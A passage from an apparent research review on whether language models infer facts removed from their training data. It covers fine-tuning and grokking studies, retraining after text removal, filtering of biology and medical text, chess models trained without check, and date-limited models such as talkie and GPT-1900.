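In the one-layer model, the link between Raul and French forms during training. Larger models can do part of the inference later, when they answer. In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tuned OLMo-7B, an open model, on sentences such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo". The model could then work out that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese. The researchers swapped old and new weights in different parts of the model and found that some parts had stored the new fact. Later parts turned "Tokyo" into "Japanese", using weights that fine-tuning hadn't needed to change.

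A second set of questions used the new fact as the second step. After learning that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo, the model had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. Balesni and colleagues did not try this pairing of a natural first fact with an invented second one. Feng and colleagues also repeated the training with some of the 32 layers frozen. The table gives the average rank of the correct consequence, where 0 is best.

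| Layers frozen | New fact is the first step | New fact is the second step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

In the first three rows, the model learned the new fact itself perfectly. The model looks up the first step of an inference in its early layers and the second in its late layers, so it needs a copy of the fact in the layers that handle that step. Ordinary fine-tuning stores a copy in both places, but the model used the new fact less well as a second step. Someone who found and erased one copy could leave the other, and the model could still make the inferences that depend on it.

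Recall of learned facts also depends on position in the sentence. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) describes models that used their fine-tuned weights at some tokens and their original weights at the rest. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first name in the sentence and at the last token was enough to recover the learned facts. Using them everywhere except those two places gave almost no correct answers.

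Feng and colleagues suggest that a model learns to infer consequences when it is trained on the consequences of facts it has already learned. They tested this with invented verbs. Each city was paired with an animal, so "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained some models on the "dax" sentences first, some on the "wug" sentences first, and some on a mix of both. All the models learned these sentences. When the models were later trained on "dax" sentences about new people, those that had started with the "wug" sentences were much worse than the others at inferring the animals.

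The order of the documents doesn't affect P(F | D), the probability of the fact given the documents. A developer could therefore train two models on the same documents in different orders, get the same exclusion result for both, and find that only one infers the missing fact. The documents that taught the skill needed for the inference needn't mention the person the fact is about, so an exclusion test aimed at that person wouldn't target them.

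Wording has a similar effect. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024), models that learned facts from narrative text picked up little more than which names occur together. They couldn't use the facts in two-step questions, but models that learned them from another kind of text could. An early part of *Physics of Language Models* (2023) describes a model that memorized biographies almost perfectly but could not answer questions about them, even after fine-tuning on questions about other people. Varying the biographies in pretraining fixed this.

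### Models trained from scratch

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on meaningless symbols, so it could not draw on earlier knowledge. The data contained 40,000 single facts, each linking one entity to another. For 95% of the facts, the data also included two-step combinations, and they tested the model on combinations left out of the data.

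After about 14,000 updates, the model had learned its training data almost perfectly, but it had never answered more than 9.2% of the new combinations correctly. After roughly 50 times as many updates, it answered nearly all of them. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. It probably happens because combining facts takes less storage than memorizing the results. In one run, memorizing everything meant storing 38,000 single facts and 273,600 combinations, whereas a model that combines facts needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 76,000 entries. Weight decay, which keeps shrinking the model's weights during training, favours the solution that needs less storage, and stronger weight decay made the change come sooner.

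Like OLMo, the model needs two copies of a fact because it looks up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper ones. The other 5% of facts never appeared in a combination, so the model could fit its training data without making the second copy. It never learned to combine these facts, even after 2 million updates. When Wang and colleagues made the lower and upper halves share their weights, the model slowly learned to combine them, because one copy could then serve both steps. This also explains why looping the layers helped the small model in the previous section.

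Comparing two facts is easier for a model than chaining them. To tell which of two people is older, a model can look up both ages in the same layers, so it needs to store each age only once. The trained model could compare entities even when their values had never appeared in a training comparison.

In a harder version of this task, which comes close to a real exclusion, Wang and colleagues removed 2,000 of 20,000 values, such as the ages of particular entities, and kept about 54 comparisons between each removed value and known ones. There were only 20 possible values, so for roughly 94% of the removed ones, at least one comparison should reveal the answer by stating that the two values are equal. The trained model compared pairs of removed values with 99.3% accuracy. When asked for the removed values directly, it gave most of them correctly, though no training document stated them, so it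 had worked them out during training. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were given the facts in the prompt, scored at most 37.3% on the comparisons, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) recovered missing facts in another way in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* Suppose the training data leave out that Russ's spouse is Hay, but include where Russ's spouse was born and other facts about Hay. In the symbolic version of this test, the model correctly named the spouse. A transformer reads from left to right, so its internal state after "Russ's spouse" is the same whether or not more words follow. Training on the longer question therefore also shapes the answer to the shorter one.

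A model can also lose the ability to state a fact it has inferred while still using it. When Ye and colleagues removed all the single facts that the training combinations relied on, the model at first stated some of them correctly. It later stopped, while its answers to new two-step questions kept improving.

They also divided the learning into three stages. The model first memorized its training data, then combined facts that had each appeared in other combinations. Finally, it could use a fact that had never appeared in a combination, but only as the first step. In further runs, it reached the last stage when 80% of the single facts were of the kind used in combinations, but not when 50% or 30% were.

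Finding the middle term, such as "Hay", in a model's internal state does not show that the model can make the inference. Ye and colleagues could identify the middle term 92% of the time in the first stage, when the model could not yet answer new combinations. A better sign was that different questions with the same middle term produced similar internal states. Even this similarity was not sufficient, because the model also had to learn the second step.

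Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small models on chains of two to four facts. The training data the models needed grew exponentially with the number of steps, and the number of layers they needed grew in proportion to the number of steps. A model that has to answer immediately may therefore be unlikely to infer a fact that follows only from a long chain.

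### How far this applies to large-scale pretraining

None of these experiments examines the internals of a large model that inferred an excluded fact during its original pretraining. The best evidence for a single added direction comes from fine-tuning that could change only one layer, and this restriction makes a simple mechanism more likely. In pretraining, every weight can change, and the model has to form its concepts while it learns how they are connected. Mehri and Schütze let all the weights change and tested models with up to 27 billion parameters, but they also started with pretrained models and trained them on each example 20 times.

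The models trained from scratch could not rely on earlier training, but their data looked nothing like ordinary text. Ye and colleagues argue that the proportions in the data are realistic, since most things people write about appear in many connections and only a few appear in isolation. But they describe their findings as preliminary guidance for large models, which probably handle knowledge differently. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same data, it reached all three stages, but its performance in the third fluctuated widely.

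The failures in these small models don't reliably show what large models cannot do. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of early models, reports that seeing "A robin is a bird" in pretraining did not make "Robins can fly" more likely. Current models do much better with ordinary facts, perhaps because well-known facts appear in so many roles in pretraining text that the model has a copy everywhere an inference requires one. Models are less likely to use a premise that appears in only a few documents, always in the same form.

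Feng and colleagues came closer to real pretraining, because they studied ordinary language models and found the effect of document order in four of them. But they imitated pretraining by continuing to train existing models, and the inferences often appeared only at certain learning rates, the setting that determines how far each update moves the weights. A developer could therefore change what a model infers from the same documents by changing the learning rate.

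## Retraining models after text is removed

The most direct way to test whether a model can recover missing text is to delete the text from its training data, retrain from scratch, and see whether the new model still produces it. The original model is the control, because its training differed only in including the deleted text. Retraining from scratch avoids a weakness of the fine-tuning experiments, which start from a model that has already learned from a huge collection of other text.

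In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether its most likely continuation matched the next 25 exactly. The smallest model completed 76,648 of these 50-token sequences, and the largest completed 175,813.

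For each model size, they deleted the completed sequences from the data and trained a new model on the rest. The mildest filter deleted only exact copies of all 50 tokens. Stricter filters deleted every 50-token stretch that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with any of these sequences. The table shows roughly how much of the data each filter kept and what share of the deleted sequences the new models could still complete.

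| Shortest match deleted | Data kept | 350M model | 774M model | 1.6B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 99.95% | 47.9% | 40.1% | 40.1% | 40.7% |
| 20 tokens | 99.4% | 9.8% | 9.2% | 8.0% | 8.7% |
| 10 tokens | 98.4% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| 5 tokens | 69.1% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

In each row, the developer could prove that the data contained no match of the stated length. The new models still completed about 40% of the sequences after exact removal, and about 1% after removal of every five-token match. Removing the five-token matches eliminated nearly a third of the training data, because so many ordinary phrases share five tokens with at least one of the sequences.

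Liu and colleagues tested only text that the first model had memorized, so these percentages don't apply to deleted text in general. Models tend to memorize text that appears repeatedly on the web, often in slightly different versions.

### Near-copies and patterns

To find out how the models completed deleted text, Liu and colleagues picked six of the surviving sequences at random, two from each of the three milder filters. They searched the original data for passages that differed from these by fewer than 20 token edits, and found near-copies of all six. One was the opening of the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, and another copy of it in the data lacked a comma, which broke the 50-token match. Others came from templates, such as an advertisement for custom essays that appears on many pages with only the topic changed.

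Six sequences are a small sample, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the resources the search required, and none of them came from the strictest filter. The sequences that survived the strictest filter were mostly simple patterns, such as the alphabet, a run of consecutive dates or the ten times table. A model can continue these without having seen any particular document. To check this, Liu and colleagues gave the surviving sequences to two models trained on other data. As the filter got stricter, these models completed a larger share of the sequences, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, acting as a judge, classed more of them as patterns.

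After retraining on data that had passed through the strictest filter, the model could still complete a numbered list of US presidents with their terms of office. Given George Washington's term and the start of John Adams's, it filled in the end of Adams's term and then the names and dates of Thomas Jefferson and James Madison. This requires knowing the facts as well as following a pattern. The filter had removed one wording of the list, but the facts remained in the data because many history pages state them in other words.

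Liu and colleagues found no completions that went beyond near-copies and recognizable patterns. The sequences that survived removal are therefore good evidence that overlap tests miss some relevant text, but not that models inferred missing facts.

These results are also weak evidence that models can't infer missing facts, because the test required the model to produce 25 tokens in exactly the right order. The same facts can be worded in many ways, so a model could infer every fact in a deleted paragraph and still fail the test.

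Researchers often judge unlearning by comparing the model with one retrained without the text, but here even the retrained models could reproduce some of the removed text. Liu and colleagues also showed that people can deliberately build datasets that evade overlap tests.

### Ten experiments in one training run

Retraining a model for every question takes a lot of compute. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) instead ran ten experiments in a single training run. They repeated the training of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens and changed 1.8% of the data. One experiment added invented facts, another added mathematics problems, and another removed 1,000 sequences to repeat the test by Liu and colleagues. The original OLMo-2-1B, trained on the unchanged data, served as the control for all ten.

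Bordt and Pawelczyk's new model completed 74.4% of the removed sequences word for word. They removed only exact 50-token copies, so the comparable figure from the earlier study is about 40%. A likely reason for their higher rate is that their model was trained on about six times as much text, which probably contained more near-copies, but the two studies also used different datasets.

Experiments can share a training run only if they don't affect one another. To test this, Bordt and Pawelczyk took a partly trained model, trained it briefly on the data from one experiment, and measured the outcomes of the others. They found no significant effects. This check doesn't suit the removal experiment, probably because a partly trained model may already have seen the sequences that the experiment removes. But interference seems unlikely to explain such a high rate, since the ten experiments together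 barely changed the model's general performance. The model trained with them answered 55.2% of 10,000 held-out benchmark questions correctly, compared with 55.5% for the original.

### Assembling a text from partial copies

In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much near-copies of a text contribute to a model's memory of it. They generated artificial passages of 100 tokens and flipped a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. They then continued training four small open models on data that contained the chosen passages along with altered copies, and measured how well a statistical test could tell from a model's predictions which passages the model had been trained on.

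A copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced had 60% to 65% of the effect of an exact copy, so two such copies together had more effect than one exact copy. A copy with half its tokens replaced still had 13% to 19% of the effect.

The models could also piece a passage together from fragments. Shilov and colleagues cut each passage into 20-token pieces and scattered them through the data. For GPT-Neo, one of the four models, a set of these pieces had 0.48 times the effect of an exact copy. When they kept the pieces in order, with one random token between them, the figure rose to 0.83. The model had apparently learned to connect pieces across the gaps. A filter that deletes only exact matches of 50 tokens would leave all of these pieces in the data.

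Near-copies are common even after developers remove duplicate documents. In SlimPajama, a large dataset deduplicated this way, a sequence with 1,000 exact copies had on average 3,000 more copies within 10 edits and over 20,000 within 50.

The effect in these tests depended mainly on shared tokens rather than shared meaning. Replacing words with others that fitted the context preserved only slightly more of the effect than replacing them at random, and paraphrases helped mainly through the words they shared with the original. Someone who wants to stop a model from reciting a text should therefore look first for near-copies.

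The experiment shows how much near-copies strengthen a model's memory of a passage that is also in the training data. It doesn't by itself show that near-copies can replace a deleted text, because the data always included one exact copy of each chosen passage. The retraining studies show that models can recite passages even when every exact copy has been removed.

### Removing a whole subject

After a developer deletes a passage, other documents usually still state the same facts. Deleting a whole subject removes most of those documents too, so the model would have to infer the missing facts from related subjects.

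O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, leaving out text about biology relevant to biological weapons. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a long list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They then tested the models on questions from a public benchmark of harmless knowledge related to the removed subject.

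Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original multiple-choice questions, compared with 25% for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version with 1,076 questions in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. On this version, the filtered models scored about the same as chance. Filtering had only minor effects on tests of general knowledge, including high-school and college biology.

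The filtered models did well on similar questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so they could understand such questions and lacked only the knowledge.

A score at chance is good evidence that models of this size did not reconstruct the removed subject. Filters miss some documents, and general biology contains clues to many specialized facts. If the models had learned much of the missing material from either source, they should have done better than guessing.

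We can't tell from the score why the models failed, though. Many of the questions are about the results of particular experiments, which may not follow from general biology. The filter was also designed to remove too much rather than too little, so it probably took out many clues along with the statements of the facts. A capable reader might have done no better with the same documents.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on data from which they had removed medical text while trying to keep biology. They compared deleting whole documents with removing only the medical tokens. Their largest filtered models did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Removing medical tokens lowered biology scores slightly and didn't change scores in other subjects.

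Rathi and Radford also measured how well the models predicted medical articles. The largest model trained without medical tokens did no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Part of this difference probably comes from medical phrases in documents about other subjects, which document filtering leaves in place. Rathi and Radford compare this to GPT-2, which learned some basic French from phrases quoted in its English training documents.

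Rathi and Radford wanted to remove whatever improves a model's medical ability, but their filter looked for tokens that contain medical knowledge. They acknowledge the difference, since some text improves medical ability without containing medical knowledge. Their filter would keep such text, even though it is a clue to what was removed.

Removing a subject from the training data doesn't always reduce a model's performance on that subject to chance. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, published in October 2026, studied models trained on protein sequences instead of text. A model trained without viral data predicted laboratory measurements of viral proteins less accurately than an unfiltered model, with a rank correlation 0.116 lower. On other proteins, the two models' correlations differed by at most 0.010. Training on the remaining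 proteins therefore did not fully make up for the missing ones.

### Chess without check

Chess makes it easier to see what a model can infer from the remaining data, because the rules determine which moves are legal. A player whose king is in check, meaning under attack, must respond. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models only on games without checks, then showed them the first check in games the models had not seen.

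Among the legal replies, the models gave the highest probability to the move actually played in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on ordinary games. These similar results may overstate how much the models recovered, because the test compares only legal moves with one another, and a move that gets the king out of check may also be natural for other reasons.

A harder test used pairs of positions and the same two candidate moves for each pair. Only the first move was legal in one position, and only the second was legal in the other. A model that ignored the board would always prefer the same move, so it would never get both positions right. Among the models trained without checks, the smallest (9.7 million parameters) got both right in 65% of pairs and the largest (163 million) in 78%, compared with 93% to 97% for models trained on ordinary games. The models trained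 without checks had therefore inferred part of a rule they had never seen used.

They could do this because games without checks still contain clues. Players never move their king onto an attacked square, or move a piece that is shielding the king from attack. In a related experiment, Marosi and Antal stopped training a model on positions where a move could expose the king in this way. Their estimate of how much the model learned about check from the rest of the data fell by 63%, compared with 19% or 33% when they removed other positions at random.

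The related experiments left the replies to check in the text the models read, but did not train the models to predict them. A search of the training data would still find the replies, so only the games without checks truly exclude them. But the related experiments allow finer measurements. One such model gave 48% of its probability to moves that were illegal only because the king was in check, compared with 2% for a model with full training. It could still rank the legal escapes sensibly, even though it had not learned that escaping was required.

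Marosi and Antal express what the rest of the data teaches as a number τ, which they call corpus support. They compare two models that predict everything else equally well, one trained without the replies to check and one with them. For each model, the odds are the probability of legal replies divided by the probability of moves that leave the king in danger. Then

odds without training on replies / odds with it = τ / (1 + τ).

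As the models got better at predicting everything else, τ fell from about 0.15 to 0.015, so the odds of the model without this training dropped from about 13% of the other model's to 1.5%. The gap can widen even if both models improve, as long as the fully trained one improves faster. At the same level of general progress, τ showed no trend with model size.

### What a low score can hide

A model may have learned most of what a skill requires and still score close to zero on a test of it. Marosi and Antal also trained models on SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as strings of characters and marks where a ring of atoms closes with a digit. A model that wasn't trained on the closing digits gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004. After two updates with that training restored, the probability was 0.36.

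To check that fast learning reflected knowledge of the missing skill, researchers gave chess models a false rule, made by consistently swapping the labels of the moves. A new model learned the true and false rules about equally fast. But models already trained on the rest of the game data needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the false rule as the true one. The rest of the data had prepared them for the true rule in particular, though their scores didn't show this.

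The model may not have been able to state the missing material before the extra training. But a low score alone doesn't show whether a model has learned nothing about a subject or lacks only the last step.

In the study's largest test, which was closer to ordinary use, Marosi and Antal trained a 7-billion-parameter model after reducing text about Rust, a programming language, to 3% of its usual share. When this model and an unfiltered one predicted other text equally well, the filtered model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for the unfiltered model. In a separate test, 18% of the filtered model's Rust programs compiled, compared with 45% of the unfiltered model's. Some of the filtered model's ability with Rust must have come from the remaining 3%, and some probably came from other programming languages with similar features. The results don't show how much each contributed.

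### Why larger models might differ

The largest text models in these studies have about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest commercial systems probably have. O'Brien and colleagues leave the effect of scale to future work. *DETER* (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with up to about a billion parameters, and warns that its trends may not hold for larger models or other subjects.

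The evidence on model size is mixed. Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size, which suggests that larger models did not make up for missing medical text by inferring its contents. Marosi and Antal's formula could explain this result, because τ falls as models make more general progress, and larger models usually make more.

Although the gap grew, the filtered models still got better at predicting medical text as they got larger, only more slowly than the unfiltered models. Whether a model can produce a particular excluded fact depends on how much it has learned, not on how far it is behind another model. In the chess test with paired positions, the larger model also recovered more of the missing rule.

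Small models are also a poor guide because they learn slowly even from text that states a fact outright. In an experiment by Bordt and Pawelczyk, a program inserted paraphrases of four invented texts during training and adjusted their number to reach a modest target. It inserted 26 million tokens of paraphrases, and the final model answered 25% of the questions about the texts correctly. A model that needs so many statements of a fact is unlikely to infer one from a few scattered clues. The strongest models of 2026 can combine several separately learned facts in a single answer, which older models mostly could not, so they might also infer more from the science that a filter leaves in the training data.

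None of the studies of filtered science sorted its questions by whether the answers could be inferred from the remaining documents, so a score at chance may cover both facts that no reader could infer and facts that these models were too weak to infer. A larger model could do better only on the second kind. Researchers could separate the two by having experts mark which answers follow from the remaining text, then testing increasingly large models on those questions.

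## Models trained only on old text

The filters in the retraining studies could miss documents, and nobody knew which of the removed facts a good reader could have worked out from the remaining text. Training only on old text helps with both problems. Text from before 1900 doesn't describe a discovery made in 1915, so a developer who trains a model only on that text excludes the discovery in every wording. Historical records also show that people worked out some discoveries from much the same text.

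A date-limited model is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date. If it states a discovery made after that date, it must have inferred the discovery, guessed it, taken it from the prompt, or learned it from later text accidentally included in the training data.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could develop general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915, on its own. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "AGI Einstein test" and cites a 2025 *TIME* article for it.

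Einstein needed little evidence from after 1911 to develop general relativity. Special relativity, the mathematics of curved spaces and the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit had all been described in print by then. But those texts didn't make the theory certain, and it won wide acceptance only after astronomers measured the bending of starlight during the eclipse of 1919. In Uzunoglu and colleagues' terms, the theory belonged to the frontier of plausible unseen statements. A model that passed the test would have identified a true hypothesis that its data left in doubt, which is harder than deducing something the data entail.

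### What talkie can do

The best-known date-limited model is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) released in April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. In *Introducing talkie*, they said they hoped to follow it that summer with a model at the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) still described talkie as one of the largest models of its kind.

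To see how well talkie anticipates the future, Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature and measured how much each one surprised the model. The measure is

surprise = −log₂ P(text) / (length of the text in bytes),

where P(text) is the probability the model gives to the whole description. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

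A model with no information about later events should produce a curve like this. But the curve is a weak test of inference, because even an ideal reader in 1930 could not have predicted most of what happened in 1960. Descriptions of later events also contain names and words that are rare or absent in the model's training data, and these raise surprise whether or not the event was predictable.

In another test, Levine and colleagues had models write short programs in Python, a language that first appeared in 1991. They put a few example programs in the prompt and allowed 100 attempts per problem. Models trained on old text did far worse than models of the same design trained on the modern web, though they improved slowly with more training computation. Every correct solution was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt contained a function that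 encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and a model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

Levine and colleagues think this suggests that talkie understands inverse functions. If so, talkie applied an old idea to Python code. It got Python's syntax from the prompt and could not have inferred it from its training data, because nothing written before 1931 determines how a language invented 60 years later marks the start of a function.

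### Telling a leak from an inference

When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt. It also listed laws from his presidency, including the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act. A reader in 1930 might have guessed Roosevelt, who was governor of New York, had just won re-election by a wide margin and was an obvious candidate for president, but could not have worked out the names of the laws. The model can also give some accurate details of the Second World War and of the division of Germany after it.

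Arbitrary facts are useful for detecting leaks of later text into the training data, because a model can't infer them. If a model meant to be trained only on text from before general relativity proposed curved spacetime, a researcher could ask it who first solved Einstein's equations for a star, or where astronomers went to watch the 1919 eclipse. A correct answer would be strong evidence that the training data covered the theory, but a wrong answer would be much weaker evidence that it didn't, since models fail to retain many details of their training data.

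Levine and colleagues filtered their data with a classifier that looked for anachronistic phrases, but later text still got through. A library may record the wrong date for a modern book, or an old book may carry a modern introduction and footnotes. Text from before 1931 exists only on paper, so a program also has to transcribe scanned pages. Levine and colleagues used older software for this because they found that modern AI systems sometimes insert modern facts.

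Modern influences can also enter after pretraining, when developers teach a model to hold a conversation. Talkie's developers used one modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade its answers and trained it on conversations with another, Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this makes its behaviour less true to its period, and an earlier version answered in the style of web lists after this stage. An exclusion proof that covered only the pretraining run would not rule out these later influences.

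Luo and colleagues avoided most contamination from later text with TypewriterLM, a 7.2-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913. The answers used to train it for conversation could contain only words from a source passage written before the cutoff, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

### Measuring whether a cutoff held

To check the cutoffs, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025 and measured surprise in much the same way as Levine and colleagues. Surprise began to rise around each date-limited model's cutoff and stayed higher afterwards, but it was roughly flat for a modern Llama model.

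An average over many events can hide a few leaks, so the researchers also asked the models about 1,744 of the events one at a time. A modern Gemini model judged the answers. The table shows the share of events for which each model gave correct information that wasn't in the question. The last column shows scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult grade-school science questions, for versions of the same models without conversation training. Guessing would score about 25%.

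| Model | Parameters | Text up to | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13B | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% | 35.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2B | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% | 27.9% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3B | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% | 23.9% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.3B | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% | 22.9% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2B | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 22.0% |

The figures for later events can understate how much leaked, because a model that recalls little of what it has read will also recall little of the leaked text. TypewriterLM produced correct information about only 20.3% of the events before its cutoff. If it recalls leaked events equally often, its 0.6% for later events means that about 3% of them were in the training data (0.6 / 20.3). The same calculation gives 1.7% for talkie. Both estimates are rough. Leaked events probably appear in fewer documents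 than old ones, which would make the true share higher. Lucky guesses based on the question would make it lower.

Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the way library catalogues date journals and other series. The catalogue may give the year in which the series began, so a volume from the 1960s can carry a date before 1913. A developer could therefore prove that every record in this dataset had a catalogue date of 1913 or earlier, even though the model had been trained on text about the 1964 Act.

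This error is a particular problem for the relativity test. Scientists publish in long-running journals, so the volumes most likely to be included by mistake may include the ones that report the discovery.

### A cutoff for books without dates

Old Chinese texts are harder to filter by date, because the main open collections give no publication dates. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) tried to train a model on Chinese text written before 1840. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines, which assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting dataset contained little text from after 1644, except for scattered material from well after 1840. When Liu gave the model a list of emperors' reign names ending with the one in use in 1840, the model continued with the next one.

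Liu then had a modern language model classify the books from their titles, catalogue categories and opening characters, and deleted paragraphs containing names that indicated a later date. The final model has 983 million parameters and was trained on 12,262 books. The first version continued "fire-wheel carriage", a nineteenth-century Chinese word for a train, with "what is now called a train". The second generated an explanation that the name came from the force of fire, which it could have derived from the parts of the word.

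To measure the new cutoff, Liu used court histories compiled after 1840 that describe each year in turn, including many years before the cutoff. The histories were not in the training data, but many of the records behind them were. Liu divided the new model's surprise by that of Qwen2.5-7B, a modern model, to allow for passages that are hard for any model. For events up to 1820, the result was 0.958, and for events after 1840 it was 1.326. Dividing the second by the first gives

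1.326 / 0.958 ≈ 1.38,

compared with about 1.00 for modern models put through the same calculation.

Liu also trained smaller models to see what affects this number. One trained on the same books scored 1.33. Another, trained on those books plus the later court records and some other late works (2.7% more text), scored 1.16. The two models began to differ for events of the 1820s, well before the nominal cutoff, because court officials did not finish the chronicle of the reign that began in 1821 until 1856. Excluding text written after a cutoff therefore also removes much of the record of the years just before it.

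The measure responds to large bodies of missing text, but it can't certify that the data are clean. Liu searched the final dataset for markers that the cleaning rules had not used and found at least four whole books that may date from after 1840, as well as a medical classic that still has 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor. None of Liu's tests on the model would have revealed this material. One stray book hardly matters for an ordinary event, but it could state the discovery that a researcher wanted the model to infer.

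One of Liu's tests also gives a small example of partial inference. Educated men in old China had a courtesy name as well as a given name, and the two were often related in meaning. The model had to pick each person's courtesy name from four options, so chance was 25%. It was right 82% of the time for people who died before 1800 and 35% of the time for people born in 1840 or later, whom it should never have read about. The model may have beaten chance on the later group by using the link in meaning, though it could also have favoured common names.

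### Physics from before 1900

Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis (2026) comes closer to the test that Hassabis proposed. Its model, GPT-1900, has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Hla's notes on one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, describe further training with reinforcement learning, which uses a reward to strengthen the model's better answers. In this training, the model must explain observations that nineteenth-century physics cannot account for, including evidence about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and about the light that hot objects emit.

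The prompts supply a good part of the discovery. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* that the ability AI most lacks for work like Einstein's is posing the right question. When a prompt presents an observation and includes the question of why the old theory fails, the model doesn't have to come up with that question itself. Some of the evidence may also be newer than the training text. Philipp Lenard published the most telling measurements of the photoelectric effect in 1902, and a prompt that includes them gives the model evidence it could not have seen in training. If E is the evidence in the prompt, the test concerns P(F | D, E), which can be much higher than P(F | D).

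For a developer worried about misuse, a prompt that contains only public observations is a realistic test, since a user could write the same one. But if a model made the discovery from such a prompt, that would be weak evidence that it already held the discovery in its weights.

GPT-1900 could also have been trained on later text. According to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the version on which Hla built the physics models, the additional physics texts ran up to 1905. Max Planck proposed in December 1900 that hot objects emit energy in fixed amounts, so those texts could have contained part of the idea of light quanta. Hla's notes on a sister model, *GPT-1905*, describe it as knowing Planck's early work. The idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, which led to general relativity, would be a better test, because Einstein didn't think of it until 1907.

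Hla also built a stricter series, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, whose added physics texts stop at 1900. Modern knowledge could still enter through its conversation training. Luo and colleagues report that GPT-1900 learned to converse from answers written freely by modern models, and the stricter series includes the same kind of training.

Reinforcement learning could give a model later knowledge without any later text. If a grader rewards answers that agree with modern physics, the rewards will push a model that tries many explanations at random towards the right one. A search of the training documents for that explanation would find nothing, because the information came from the grader's scores.

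GPT-1900's score on the science questions is another reason for caution. The questions were written for schoolchildren, and its score of 23.9% was no better than guessing. If such a model produces a sentence that resembles a famous insight, the wording more likely came from chance or from training on the task than from reasoning.

### Renaming famous discoveries

Yakura and colleagues point out that telling a model to forget everything after a date such as 1911 does not reliably remove its later knowledge, though this would be much easier than training a strong model only on old text. Researchers can instead disguise the discovery so that a modern model doesn't recognize it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a small test of this kind, published in October, on an open 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI.

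The model had to pick, from two rival explanations, the one that reinterpreted the existing theory, as Einstein did when he dispensed with the aether, the medium that Hendrik Lorentz's theory required. Three of the five cases came from the history of science, and the researchers made up the other two. The disguised versions replaced every name and symbol with a neutral one. The researchers ran each version of each case 12 times, and guessing would score 50%.

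| Case | Real names | Renamed | Renamed, without statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy, or dust dimming distant stars | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity, or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals, or ordinary crystals grown together | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
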